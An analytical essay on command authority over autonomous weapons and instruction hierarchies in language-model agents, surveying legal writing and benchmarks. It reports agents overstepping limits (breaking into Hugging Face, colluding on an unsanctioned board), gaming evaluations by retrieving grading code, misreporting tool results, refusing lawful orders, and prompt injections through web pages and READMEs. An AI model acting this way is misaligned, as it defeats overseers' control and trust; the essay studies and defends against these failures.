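Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns of a "capability gap", in which a master has the responsibility without the information, time or means to act on it. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 700 metres in 90 seconds. If a master ashore needs that long to notice an alarm, understand it and send a command, their overriding authority won't help a fishing boat 500 metres ahead. The master may also be watching other ships, since one centre can run several.

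The code addresses part of the gap. According to Neves da Luz, it calls for an override that is simple, immediately available and independent of the system it controls, and for records that let investigators reconstruct what happened. Neves da Luz wants the coming trial period to test overrides under time pressure, failing connections and rescues at sea. Those tests would be much more useful than a count of voyages without accidents, because a remote master might not use their authority on most voyages.

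### Self-defence under US rules of engagement

Under the standing rules of engagement that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, US unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Limits written for a particular mission don't remove this right, but the force used must be necessary and proportionate.

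Individual soldiers may normally defend themselves, but when they act as part of a unit, the rules treat their self-defence as part of the unit's and give the last word to the commander on the spot, who may limit it. For example, a lieutenant leading a patrol through a crowded market could order everyone to hold fire until told otherwise.

Suppose the truck stops 800 metres from the fuel depot's fence and somebody in it opens fire on the guards. The 500-metre limit is a mission rule, so the guards' commander may order the drone to shoot back. If the drone treated the limit as absolute, it would prevent the commander from carrying out a defence that the rules of engagement require. Engineers should make self-defence an exception to the limit, probably one that only the unit commander can activate by order, since software has difficulty judging hostile intent.

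The drone has no life to protect. Arkin and colleagues observe that soldiers often plead self-defence after killing civilians, and argue that a robot never needs to. They hold that an ethical robot must prioritise civilian lives over its own survival, though it may still defend soldiers under attack. If the truck shot only at the drone, the possible loss of equipment would be a poor reason to endanger people nearby.

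Authority to fire in self-defence does not make the decision to fire correct. The Patriot crew used that authority when it shot down the British Tornado, an allied aircraft.

### Orders that soldiers must refuse

A commander can also order something that the law forbids. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, says that obeying an order does not excuse a crime unless three conditions all hold:

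1. The person had a legal obligation to obey the order.
2. The person did not know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

The article treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is mainly relevant to war crimes. The article governs whom a court may punish afterwards and doesn't directly require anyone to refuse an order, but a soldier who carries out a manifestly unlawful order can't use it as a defence.

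The United States has not joined the court, but its rule is similar. Arkin and colleagues quote it as allowing the defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. According to the same sources, soldiers are bound to obey only lawful orders.

Countries differ on when a soldier may disobey an order. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, contrast the United States, where a soldier may disobey only if the act is clearly unlawful, with Germany, where an order must also respect human dignity and be of "use for service". Under the "use for service" rule, a German soldier could presumably refuse to wash an officer's private car. A robot sold to both armies would need two standards for refusal, and the German one would require it to recognise when an order violates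 human dignity.

Limiting the duty to refuse orders to "manifestly" unlawful ones partly protects discipline, because an army couldn't function if every private questioned every order. It is also fairer to privates, who often can't check the intelligence behind an order and may be punished for refusing it. A drone can't be imprisoned, so fairness gives no reason for it to obey doubtful orders. The need for discipline still does, but the standard for a machine could reasonably differ from the one for a soldier.

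### Whether a machine should refuse

Arkin and colleagues ask whether an autonomous weapon has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". They start from the soldier's duty to obey only lawful orders, then consider a robot that can't understand the ethical consequences of an order. A soldier who couldn't understand them might have a defence, but the superior who gave the order would still be guilty.

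Arkin's group expects responsibility to be easier to trace with a robot than with a soldier. If the robot stores its rules and facts in readable form, investigators can look up the information it acted on. Blame then falls on the people who designed, deployed and commanded the robot, because they controlled that information. The group explicitly excludes learning robots from this argument, which is much weaker for a modern neural network because nobody can simply read off the reasons for its actions.

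The main problem with refusal, as with Arkin's governor, is that it depends on the robot getting the facts right. Refusal stops unlawful orders from people who are better informed than the robot but have bad intentions, though it does little to stop orders that are unlawful because everyone, including the robot, has misidentified the target.

Grimal and Pollard think that the law may eventually require commanders to use machines that can refuse. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

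1. Attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians.
2. A system that catches mistaken orders is a precaution.
3. Once an army has such a system, using it is feasible.
4. Commanders must therefore use it and respect its refusals.

The first three steps are plausible if the system works well. The fourth goes too far, since a duty to consult a system doesn't include a duty to obey it. A commander might take every feasible precaution by reading the system's objection, checking the disputed fact and then deciding.

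Their design splits the decision among several independent components, each responsible for one question. They continually check the target and assess whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate. They also look for human flaws behind the order, such as revenge or self-preservation. If the machine finds that an order complies with the law of armed conflict but shows human error, it should still reject the order. The paper tests the idea on its most extreme case, a machine that refuses to launch nuclear weapons.

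Rejecting lawful orders is the most doubtful part. A commander whose friends died under fire from an enemy battery may want revenge and also have an excellent military reason to destroy the battery. A machine that refused the order because of the commander's motive would enforce a prohibition that neither the law nor the army had made. Courts sometimes examine motives, but they have months to do it and can question the commander.

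Even a machine that considered only the law would need judgement. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, uses the example of a treaty rule that requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in attacks at sea or in the air. Depending on how strictly "reasonable" is read, the rule could forbid many attacks or hardly any, and communities differ in what they find reasonable. Schieman, who teaches at the US military academy at West Point, adds that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it required, an understanding that machines had generally not achieved.

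Grimal and Pollard compare their proposal with an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot who has raised the nose too far. They acknowledge that a malfunction in such a system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max. Software on that aircraft responded to faulty sensor readings by pushing the nose down, and two crashes killed 346 people. The comparison supports automatic correction only where the machine's information is reliable and a person can quickly take back control.

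### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues make a broader proposal in *Law-Following AI* (2025), which covers software agents as well as weapons. They argue that in high-stakes settings such as government, AI agents should be loyal to the people they serve only as far as the law allows. The agents would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when ordered to. The law would place duties directly on the agents, much as it does on companies.

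This proposal partly answers Schieman's objection. Earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, and a word like "reasonable" cannot be translated that way. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read and reason about laws as people write them. A model can consider how courts have used "reasonable" and apply it to a new case. It may still judge badly, but researchers can test its judgement against that of lawyers, so the objection now depends on how often the model is wrong.

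The strongest reason for the proposal is the risk that a leader could use AI systems against the country's own citizens. Using an army this way currently requires the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, some of whom may refuse. Replacing them with what O'Keefe and colleagues call "AI henchmen", which obey whether or not an order is legal, would remove that obstacle.

If a machine can refuse orders, whoever decides what it refuses gains power. Parliament may write the law, but engineers at a company choose the training examples that teach a model what counts as a violation. If those examples lead the model to refuse lawful orders, the engineers have in effect tightened the law without a vote, and their customer may only discover this during an operation. The Pentagon feared something similar about restrictions trained into Claude. A company could even train a model to refuse orders the company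 opposes politically and claim that they are illegal.

A weapon that never refuses isn't neutral either, since it gives the same power to whoever issues its orders. The better response is to have someone other than the company set the standard. Military lawyers and a legislative committee could write test orders with agreed answers, and the army could require every model to pass before it enters service. The army could also log each refusal for a lawyer to review. Engineers would still have some influence over cases the tests don't cover, but they couldn't quietly change how a model handles the obvious ones.

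### A plain crime and a disputed fact

The disagreements between these positions matter more for some orders than for others. In the helicopter case that Arkin's group used, somebody ordered a pilot to kill a wounded man. Suppose he is unarmed, can't move and is visible on camera. In a second, hypothetical case, an officer orders a drone to bomb a school. The drone's records list the school as open, but the officer says the pupils left last month and a mortar team is firing from inside.

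| Standard | Kill the wounded man | Bomb the school |
|---|---|---|
| Article 33, for a soldier who obeys | No defence | A possible defence, if the soldier believed the officer |
| Arkin and colleagues | Refuse | Refuse, if the drone's rules protect the building |
| Grimal and Pollard | Refuse | Refuse, if the target check fails or the officer's motive is revenge |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | Refuse | Depends on how sure of illegality the agent must be |

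Everyone agrees that the machine should refuse to attack the wounded man. A mistaken refusal would also do little harm, because the army could still watch him or take him prisoner. A machine doesn't fear punishment, so it might refuse more dependably than a frightened young pilot.

The school case is harder because the law depends on the disputed fact. An empty school can be a lawful target if a mortar team is using it, but if pupils are inside, the attack is probably a crime. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) tells attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a school is not in military use. But the officer may have seen the mortar and have no doubt, while the drone may have an old list.

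The machine shouldn't refuse every order it flags as possibly criminal, because when unlawful orders are rare, most of those refusals could be wrong. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that 10 of 1,000 orders are unlawful, and that the machine flags nine of them but also 5% of the lawful ones. It would refuse about 59 orders. Only nine of those refusals (15%) would be right, and about 50 lawful attacks would not happen. Now suppose that the machine refuses only plainly criminal orders, that two of the 1,000 are plainly criminal, and that it refuses both, plus one other order by mistake. Two of its three refusals would be right.

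The narrower machine lets eight unlawful orders through, which is a serious failing. A third option is to ask the officer about all 59 suspicious orders, which would take about two hours in total at two minutes each. The drone could report that the school is listed as open and request a picture, or the name of whoever confirmed that it was empty. Two minutes is a long time under mortar fire, though, so the army would have to decide beforehand whether the drone should fire or hold if nobody answers. The treaty's presumption suggests that it should hold.

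Asking is also safer than relying on the machine's own judgement because copies of the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Among a hundred soldiers with the same order, a few would probably know that the school had closed, or notice children at a window. A hundred identical drones would all refuse the order if their outdated list still showed the school as open, and would all bomb the school if the list wrongly showed it as closed.

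An officer determined to commit a crime could lie in answer to the drone's question. A second source, such as another drone's camera, would expose some of these lies. The question would also help a court afterwards, because an officer who had read on the screen that the school was open, and had typed a reply, would find it hard to deny knowing that pupils might be inside.

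## Language-model agents with several layers of instruction

A drone that could read an officer's typed explanation and compare it with a list of schools would probably run on a language model. Arkin's governor kept its legal rules in a protected part of memory, where an officer's message could not change them. A language model usually receives its rules, the officer's order, the explanation and the list as text in a single input, and has to determine which source takes priority.

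Suppose the fuel depot buys spare parts through a language-model agent, a program in which a model operates tools such as a web browser and a payment system. The brigade has capped each order at $5,000, and the sergeant asks for a new pump by Friday. The agent opens a seller's web page, which contains a hidden instruction for AI agents to order the $9,000 pump. The brigade outranks the sergeant, and the web page has no authority, so the agent should read the instruction without acting on it.

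### Message roles and training on conflicts

The software that runs a model labels each message with a role. A system or developer message contains the standing instructions of whoever built or deployed the agent, in this case the brigade's cap. A user message contains the sergeant's request, and a tool message contains whatever the agent's tools return, including the text of the web page.

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of message sources that a model learns to follow when instructions conflict. System messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool output. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, point out that many attacks on language models are such conflicts. In a jailbreak, a user tries to override the system's safety rules. In a prompt injection, such as the seller's hidden sentence,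 text from a tool contains instructions meant to override the user's.

A role label doesn't force the model to follow the higher-ranking instruction, so developers train it on examples of conflicting instructions. One common method gives the model two answers to the same conflict, one that follows the higher-ranking instruction and one that follows the lower, and adjusts the model to make the first more likely. This training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the higher-ranking instruction. A payment system with a $5,000 limit rejects every larger order, while a trained model keeps to the limit with some probability, which may change with the wording of a web page it reads.

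### The companies' published rankings

OpenAI's published Model Spec ranks instructions by level of authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that users and developers can't override the hard rules at the top, which are mostly prohibitions. A model should therefore refuse to help a user make a bomb. But if a user asks to be roasted, the model should generally comply, because the request outranks a lower-level policy against abuse.

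OpenAI's own rules are thus at both the top and bottom of the ranking, as hard limits that override everyone else's instructions and as defaults that those instructions can override. The defaults are compatible with the narrowing rule because OpenAI permits users to change them.

This list has no separate level for law. A legal duty takes the rank of the instruction that states it, which may be one of OpenAI's hard rules at the top or a business's instruction lower down. If only the brigade's developer message mentioned procurement law, the model would rank that law below OpenAI's rules, even though the law also binds OpenAI.

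The ranking can also change without the customer's consent. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update on 18 August 2026 with guidance on false premises and on being clear about a model's limits. A further update on 29 October clarified the guidance on human intent and oversight, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

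Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes the same three parties: the company, the deploying business and the user. An army that deployed either company's model would be in the position of the business, subject to the supplier's limits. The Pentagon rejected roughly this arrangement in its dispute with Anthropic.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The 37-page draft should guide the company's models from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) announced a public consultation on the draft.

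Under that order, the purchasing agent should buy nothing and tell the sergeant if every suitable pump costs more than $5,000. But a priority for human control does not by itself determine whether the sergeant or the brigade prevails when they disagree.

Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, notes that the code applies to Microsoft's own models but not to those Microsoft hosts for other companies. A business that switched models within Microsoft's cloud could therefore get a different ranking without changing its own instructions.

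### A test with up to twelve ranks

Five levels are too few for many organisations. The depot's agent might receive instructions from the government, the brigade, a lieutenant and two sergeants, and the chat format might label several of them simply as users. Zhang and colleagues therefore built ManyIH-Bench, a set of 853 tasks in which each conflicting instruction is tagged with its rank. They prompt the model to follow as many instructions as possible and, when two conflict, to follow the one with the lower number.

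In the 427 coding tasks, the model solves a programming problem while following 12 style instructions, which have up to 12 priority ranks. For example, one instruction might require indenting the code by two spaces, another by four spaces and a third with tabs. The other 426 tasks come from 46 real-world agents and have up to seven ranks. A model passes a task only if it satisfies every instruction that should take priority, and in the coding tasks the program must also work.

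The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. The researchers' own checks found some errors in the tasks and scoring, so a perfect model might reach only about 80%.

A model can score below 50% on these agent tasks even if it usually obeys the right instruction, because it must satisfy every instruction to pass a task, and the tasks average about 13 instructions each. A model that satisfied each one 94% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 45% of such tasks (0.94^13 ≈ 0.447). This strict scoring suits weapons, where breaking one rule in 13 could be disastrous, but it makes models look worse at ranking instructions than they are.

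Strict scoring doesn't explain the whole result. Zhang and colleagues also compared coding tasks with six ranks and no conflicts to a second set with 12 ranks and up to 11 conflicts, keeping the number of winning instructions the same. Accuracy was 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points lower on the second set, depending on the model. Ranks and conflicts increased together, so the comparison can't show which of them lowered accuracy.

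More reasoning helped some models a great deal. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with reasoning turned off and 60.9% with it set to high. An agent that has to act within seconds may not have time for that much reasoning.

Scores also depended on how the prompt expressed the ranks. In a second format, a larger number meant higher priority, instead of a smaller one. This lowered GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks by 8.4 points and Opus 4.6's by 8.0. Across all 853 tasks, their scores fell by only 5.3 and 4.3 points, and Gemini's rose by 4.1.

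In another test, the researchers shifted the numbers by up to three without changing their order. For five of six models, at least 8% of the coding tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Some of these changes may be due to randomness, since a model can answer the same prompt differently twice. But a program that applied strict priority to the same tags would never make this kind of mistake, because it would only check which number was larger.

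### Resisting users and resisting tools

In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, use only two ranks at a time but test a wider range of behaviour. Their benchmark has 2,688 scenarios, of which 2,323 contain a conflict and 365 are controls without one. They ran each scenario five times on 32 model configurations.

In one group of scenarios, a user asks for something that the system message forbids. The request can be indirect, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the model is not allowed to write the word "example". In the other group, the conflicting instruction arrives in a tool's output. A user might ask a coding agent to analyse a repository whose README file contains an instruction to do something else.

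On average, models obeyed the system over the user in 84.6% of conflicts and the user over the tool in 69.6%. They passed 96.6% and 98.3% of the corresponding controls, so most failures came from the conflict rather than the task.

The two scores were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.83), so a model that resists users well usually resists tools well too. But there were large exceptions, as the table shows for four models that were run on both this test and ManyIH-Bench. The two tests may have used different settings.

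| Model | ManyIH-Bench | IH-Benchmark: system over user | IH-Benchmark: user over tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.7% | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.7% | 79.8% | 65.9% |

A buyer who tested Grok 4.20 only against disobedient users would overestimate how safely it could browse the web. Similarly, Opus 4.6 scored perfectly against tools but not on the tasks with many ranks. All of these models have since had successors, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, but neither study tested the newer models.

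Models followed some kinds of rules much less reliably than others. They obeyed 89.5% of the time when the system message banned a single tool, but only 53.2% when it banned every tool. This is a concern if an operator plans to stop an agent by telling it to do nothing.

Models were fairly good at protecting information and refusing forbidden actions when instructions in tool output told them to do otherwise. For example, they resisted 94% of attempts to make them close somebody else's support ticket. But they resisted only 45.4% of attempts to make them misreport what the tool had found. An operator who relies on the agent's report may therefore approve a bad decision even with every formal limit in place. The sergeant, for instance, might pay $4,900 for a pump because the agent wrongly said that nothing cheaper was in stock.

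A detailed warning about untrusted tool output in the system message raised the average score to 76.2%, from 63.4% with no warning. The effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Nova 2 Lite improved only from 31.6% to 35.2%. Attackers can also succeed more often by changing their wording. Models resisted 75.4% of plain injected instructions but only 64.0% of those that imitated a message boundary, acknowledged the real content and then asked the model to pause its task.

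A model could have passed many of these scenarios just by refusing to do anything. McCauley and colleagues checked for this in 10,000 responses that had passed the tool-output scenarios. The model had fully completed the user's task in 79% of them and substantially completed it in another 17%.

### Position, role and label

A system message has a different role from a user message, but it also usually comes first and often reads like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava separated these effects in *Position, Role or Label?* (October 2026) by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and changing only how it reached the model.

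Researchers wrote 1,080 scenarios in which up to five sources give incompatible instructions, such as different ways to capitalise the names in a data file. The sources are the deploying business, a configuration file, the user, a tool and a note saved from an earlier session. They tested 14 open-weight models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. Most were tested with extended reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 configurations and 1,887,356 scored replies.

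When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the configuration. The percentages count only replies that followed one of the instructions. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. If the brigade's cap and a careless exception are in the same message, these models will mostly follow whichever comes first, although neither has a higher role.

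When instructions in different messages conflicted, Alibaba's Qwen models tended to follow the later one. In all 24 Qwen configurations, when a business's policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, the models followed the later lines in most cases. A sergeant using such a model could therefore override a brigade's rule by giving a later instruction.

The policy prevailed more often with OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which the company had trained to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. It prevailed in 63% and 76% of the decided conflicts. If replies in which the model took no action count as failures, those figures fall to about 35% and 51%.

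The most surprising result is that, in tasks where the model had to call a tool or write a file, it followed a policy less often when the policy was in the system message than when the same text was at the start of a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 configurations. The system role may not be the cause, because the chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, next to the policy. In the other kinds of task, the developer role helped on gpt-oss.

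An army using one of these models would have to test where to put its rules of engagement, rather than assume that the highest-ranking message protects them best. Moving the policy to the end is also unreliable. This helped the Qwen 3 models by 20 to 48 points, but they then followed the policy in a majority of conflicts in only three of their ten configurations, and an attacker's instruction could also benefit from coming last.

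Models followed declared ranks more often when they reasoned first. The largest Qwen model followed numbered ranks in 75.7% of decided conflicts without extended reasoning and 95.4% with it. But no configuration followed the declared order in at least 95% of all its usable replies, even with only two ranks.

The models also rarely reported a conflict. The researchers' keyword search found that at most 2.9% of decided replies to a two-way conflict mentioned the problem or hedged. Arkin's governor names the rule that blocks a shot, but a sergeant whose agent silently dropped one of two instructions would have to discover this from the result.

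The study covers only three families of open models, and most of its instructions are only one line long, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest commercial systems. But the method would work on them, and a buyer could repeat it by moving the same rule to different places in the agent's own instructions.

### Training with conflicting goals

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* that some of the agents mistook messages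 from other agents for permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

Chen and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the University of California, Berkeley, looked for gaps in the examples that developers use to train models to follow such rankings. They divide a task into goals, which state what to accomplish ("Summarise this paper"), and constraints, which limit how ("in exactly three bullets"). Training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA had conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

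To fill the gap, the researchers wrote pairs of system and user messages in which each message tells the model to process the other. In one example, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside a pair of text tags, while the user's message asks it to swap capital and small letters in the system message. The right answer is the user's message, unchanged, between the tags. Since a short program can carry out either instruction, the researchers could generate the right and wrong answers automatically for 9,544 pairs.

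They trained two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it, to prefer the right answers. They then measured conflict resistance, which is performance with a conflict divided by performance on the same task without one. A model that scores 60% with a conflict and 80% without has a conflict resistance of 75%. The training raised average conflict resistance across four benchmarks by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. When they added the new pairs to part of NVIDIA's existing training set, the averages were 18.0 points higher for Qwen and 10.5 higher for Gemma than with that part alone.

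The improvement carried over to tasks very unlike the training examples. When a README contained an instruction to run an installer, the original Qwen model tried to run it. After training, the model summarised the repository and asked the user before installing anything. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed little, rising by 1.7 points for Qwen and falling by 1.1 for Gemma.

The training teaches the model to treat a lower-ranking message as material to work on. That is right for a web page, but a sergeant's message also contains real orders, and a model that applied the training too broadly might ignore them. In a small fraction of cases, the trained models performed better with a conflict than without one, which Chen and colleagues regard as a sign of excessive defence. They did not test attacks designed against the trained models, so a determined attacker might undo some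 of the gain.

### Working out which rule applies

Many of the conflicts in these tests concern style or format, such as a user's preference for tabs over spaces. These conflicts are easy to score, and they separate obedience to the ranking from a model's general reluctance to do harm. But the tests provide little evidence of how a model behaves in harder cases, where a lower-ranking instruction is urgent or has a good reason behind it, as when a sergeant under fire asks the agent to exceed the brigade's limit.

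In these tests, the model also receives the ranking of its sources. ManyIH-Bench uses randomly assigned ranks, which is a good way to test whether a model can follow any order it receives. A real agent often has to work out the order itself. If the depot's agent receives an email from someone claiming to be the brigade commander and raising the cap to $10,000, it has to decide whether the email is genuine and whether a brigade commander may change that rule. It may also need to know whether procurement law sets a lower limit for purchases without competing bids.

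None of the four studies was designed around laws or ROE. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark, DeonticBench, that tests reasoning over dense rules, but reasoning about a rule is a different skill from obeying it under pressure. A useful military test would give a model an extract from a treaty, an ROE card, a commander's order and an operator's request, without rank tags. It would score whether the model found the governing rule and, separately, whether it obeyed the rule once it had found it. The two scores would show whether to improve the model's legal knowledge or its obedience.

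IH-Benchmark also doesn't test long tasks, since each scenario has a single user message, although the agent may use several tools. Over a week of messages, the brigade might raise its cap, lower it again and replace the sergeant, and the agent would have to keep track of which instructions were still in force.

### A learned ranking or a separate checker

The brigade could avoid relying on the model's obedience by putting a separate checker between the agent and the payment system, much like Arkin's governor. The checker would compare the price of each order with the cap and block the $9,000 pump, regardless of what was on the web page.

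A checker suits rules about actions, such as which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. Models resisted only about 77% of attempts in tool output to make them break such rules. If a checker caught 95% of the remaining 23%, only about 1.2% of attempts would succeed. This assumes the checker doesn't share the model's weaknesses. Unlike a program that only compares two numbers, a second language model that reads the same web page might be misled by the same sentence.

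Simple checkers miss some violations. An agent could buy two $4,500 pumps in separate orders unless the brigade also capped the weekly total. A program that checked only prices also couldn't detect that the agent had misreported what was in stock. To get accurate stock figures, the depot needs a model that reports honestly or a second source of information.

The model must also give the checker's answer the right authority. McCauley and colleagues point out that a system may require an assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker, even though the checker's decision arrives as tool output. The system has then delegated some of its authority to the checker. A web page can't acquire that authority by claiming to contain an official decision. But a model that had learned to distrust all tool output might ignore a genuine refusal from the checker. Having the checker block the payment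 itself is safer, because the limit then holds even if the model ignores the message.

A separate checker also shifts control of the ranking from the supplier to the brigade. The supplier trains the model, but the brigade can write and test its own checker, and keep using it after switching models.

The model's training still matters after a refusal, because an agent that treats the refusal as an obstacle may look for a way round it. OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), said that on 19 July five of its agents had run commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. An agent with that kind of access could raise the cap from $5,000 to $10,000 before placing its order, so the brigade should keep the checker's code and settings on a machine the agent can't reach.
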